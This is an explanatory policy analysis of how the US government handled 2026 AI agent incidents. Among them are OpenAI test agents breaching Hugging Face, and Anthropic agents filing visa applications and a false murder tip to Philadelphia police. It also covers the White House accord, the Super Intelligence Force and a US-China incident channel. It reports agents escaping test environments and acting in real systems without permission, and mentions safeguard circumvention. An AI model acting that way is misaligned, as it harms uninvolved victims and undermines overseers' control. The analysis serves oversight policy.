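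| Incident | Agents acted | Company found out | Victim learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

The Philadelphia police did not hear about the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. Anthropic found most of its cases by reading records of past tests, in a review it began in July and later widened to include minor misbehaviour.

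The strongest public reaction from a national-security body came after these small incidents. On 9 October the leaders of Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and everyone affected, and make amends. The group did not yet exist in July, when the much worse attack took place. The detailed public accounts of that attack came from OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Unless an agency had independently worked out who was responsible, officials could not have known before 20 July that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

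### How the incidents compare with the plans

RAND's Robot Insurgency game, in which players respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, is the nearest thing to a public rehearsal for these events. They worried about how to identify the attacker, shut it down and reach the companies involved.

In the game, a facilitator told the players after a week that AI agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the real attack to identify its agents. Investigators often recognise a foreign hacking group by comparing its tools and targets with those in earlier attacks, but an agent that has just escaped has no earlier attacks to compare. The best evidence is in the developer's records. An intelligence agency can help by ruling out known hacking groups, but it would still have to ask each AI company to check its tests.

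OpenAI dealt with its own agents, so the July attack didn't test whether the government could have ordered a shutdown. A closer test came in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after Amazon told officials how a user could get around the safeguards (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer worldwide. By the end of the month, it had agreed to look for security risks, strengthen Fable 5's filters and work with officials on protocols.

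The government can therefore take a commercial model out of service quickly when the developer cooperates. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they probably would not cover a model that a company is testing on its own computers. They also would not stop a copy that had already escaped. If the danger came from the Pentagon's own fuel-planning agent, officials could order their staff to stop it, but they would still need the vendor's engineers to find out whether other customers' agents had the same fault.

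The October disclosures suggest that coordinating with the companies is still a problem. The State Department and the Philadelphia police each learned about their cases from Anthropic. Relying on the company in this way is manageable for 20 forms and one false tip. But if one company's agents were entering hundreds of networks at once, every victim would ask the same few engineers for help, and someone in government would have to decide which victims the engineers helped first.

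### "Unilateral disarmament"

The incidents also led to an argument about whether to slow AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Eleven days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected such calls as "unilateral disarmament", MeriTalk reported. He acknowledged AI has risks but said the United States had to maintain its dominance.

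Stanley's comparison treats AI capability like a stock of missiles, where a country becomes weaker if it gives some up and its rival doesn't. This is partly right, because if China is only months behind, a year's pause by American companies alone could end their lead. But that lead didn't protect Hugging Face from an American company's agents, and a larger lead wouldn't have either.

The objection also applies only to a slowdown by one side. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. The objection is fair against that bill, because Congress can't bind Chinese laboratories. But Sanders has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause, and the objection wouldn't apply if both sides kept to it. The difficulty would be checking that China was complying.

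Republicans were critical too. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His inquiry concerns what the company did and when it knew about the breach, so unlike a pause, it doesn't require anyone to settle how far ahead the United States is.

A slowdown that began in September would not have prevented the July attack, because the models already existed. It might give engineers time to build better test environments before the next models arrive. Officials could also require those environments without slowing research in general, although companies would have to wait until the environments were ready.

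### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists six signatories to the White House accord of 29 September: Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them, though both run data centres that other companies' models depend on. Besides promising to keep their models from hacking into other systems, the signatories agreed to let independent auditors assess whether the models work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

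The companies were slow to agree on dates. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment by the end of the month, CNA reported. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

These deadlines are for setting up controls, so meeting them won't show that the controls work. A company could hire an auditor, adopt a standard and convene its board on time, and its agents could still break out of a test. Better measures would be the number of times agents reached a real system without permission and how long the company took to notice. Auditors could collect both figures from test records, as Anthropic's review did.

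The accord appears to have no legal force, and Trump describes it as self-policing. If a signatory's agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary law to recover its losses.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Hindustan Times, Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

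The group has far more political weight than the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI, but much less time. It has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is probably 12 February 2027, because the White House said that the first meeting formally established the group, but it would be 1 February if the 120 days run from the announcement. Even with the later deadline, the group will have only 12 days to see how the companies' minimum standards are working before it reports.

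According to Hindustan Times's description of the charter, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and what might happen if the government regulates too much. The group is also looking at dangers to critical infrastructure, including banks, power, transport, farming, water and emergency services. One question in the charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

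That list fits a hostile attacker better than a misbehaving agent, because it describes someone breaching a company, hacking it or tricking its model into ignoring its safeguards. If a model applied for 20 visas on its own, a lawyer could argue that the company need not report it. The White House account of the first meeting adds "other issues" to a similar list, which could cover such cases. The leaders' October statement was clearer because it referred to incidents involving a company's models, whoever caused them.

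Michael's committee covers reporting, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility. A separate working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross oversees the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Cairncross has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that some of his AI specialists have left. Sacks is leading a risk study, and the president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

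Michael is in the most awkward position because he oversees the Pentagon office that is trying to spread AI through the armed forces as fast as possible, and is also designing the system for reporting failures. He knows what a useful warning would contain. But the White House describes a system in which laboratories warn the government, and it isn't clear that the Pentagon would have to report its own agents in the same way. If the fuel agent entered a shipping company's network, the company would need a warning just as much.

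On 12 November Michael described his work towards national standards for how developers report safety incidents, CNA said. The group also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and other infrastructure owners to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December. The meeting with the accord's signatories took place three weeks after Michael's report.

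### Self-policing or legal duties

The administration's first argument for self-policing is competition with China. Kupor says there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if the United States slowed down. He also says the government will not simply take the companies' word. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors report to company boards while officials can still check compliance and take enforcement action. He points out that companies already face product-liability law. Clayton has told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

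This doesn't rely on trust alone, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that promised an audit and secretly skipped it might be breaking existing law. Developers also understand their own models best, and a detailed rule Congress wrote this year might be useless against next year's agents.

Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prefers to compare AI with finance. He expects rules to develop through discussion, as they did when financial regulators worked with banks on risk models. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body. But American finance is a poor example of a voluntary system. The law requires most brokerage firms to belong to the industry's regulatory body, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC approves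 its rules. An AI body with those powers would need an act of Congress, and the group's first meeting didn't discuss new laws.

Critics think the government needs legal powers now. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that Clayton's group lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether the group would produce real protections or mainly publicity. Trahan has also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill with Republican support that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan (2026) reported in August that she wants this oversight to be where it "can be seen and questioned" and not inside the security agencies. Clayton's group is open to the same objection because an intelligence director leads it.

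The critics' best evidence is the October statement, which told companies that notifying the government was "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to do so. Officials who believe that prompt notification is a matter of national security have little reason to rely on companies to comply voluntarily.

A simple duty to notify would still have achieved little in the Philadelphia case. If the law had given Anthropic three days after discovering the false tip to report it, the police would have learned about it after 75 days instead of 81. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and check the records regularly. Otherwise, a company could avoid having to report incidents by not checking for them.

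The same danger exists under the voluntary system. Anthropic searched for minor incidents and published them, and the government publicly rebuked it. A rival that never searched would have nothing to disclose and would look safer. Aviation offers a way around this. American airlines must report accidents, while pilots who report their own smaller mistakes to a NASA-run programme get some protection from penalties. The law could require AI companies to report any unauthorised entry into a real system, with leniency for those that find it themselves and report it promptly.

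### The channel to China

The incidents so far have mostly had American victims. Australia is the clearest foreign victim and, as a close US ally, would readily believe that an American company had made a mistake, but China might not. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

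Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that month that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could be useful even if the channel is never needed in an emergency, since engineers in both countries have to keep agents inside their test environments.

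EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The two sides also hadn't publicly defined an incident. The definition affects staffing, because a stolen model is a matter for intelligence agencies and police, while an escaped agent is mainly one for engineers.

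Separately, Pentagon and PLA officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon announced no specific agreements, and the group deals with military crises in general. It could still matter for AI, because a commander who sees an intrusion into a military network will probably contact another officer before contacting the Treasury.

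Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that both countries should keep AI under human control. Without a shared text, each side can decide for itself what counts as a "major" action.

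The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely.

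Past experience with such channels is discouraging. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but seldom used it afterwards. A channel that either side can close in a political dispute may be unavailable when a warning is most urgent.

What American officials can say over the channel also depends on what AI companies tell them. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and gets into the computers of a Chinese port. China sees an intrusion from American servers and calls Washington. If the company hasn't yet checked its records, the American official can truthfully say that the government ordered no attack, but can't explain what happened or promise that it has stopped. In July OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents, a long time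 for a rival to wait for an explanation.
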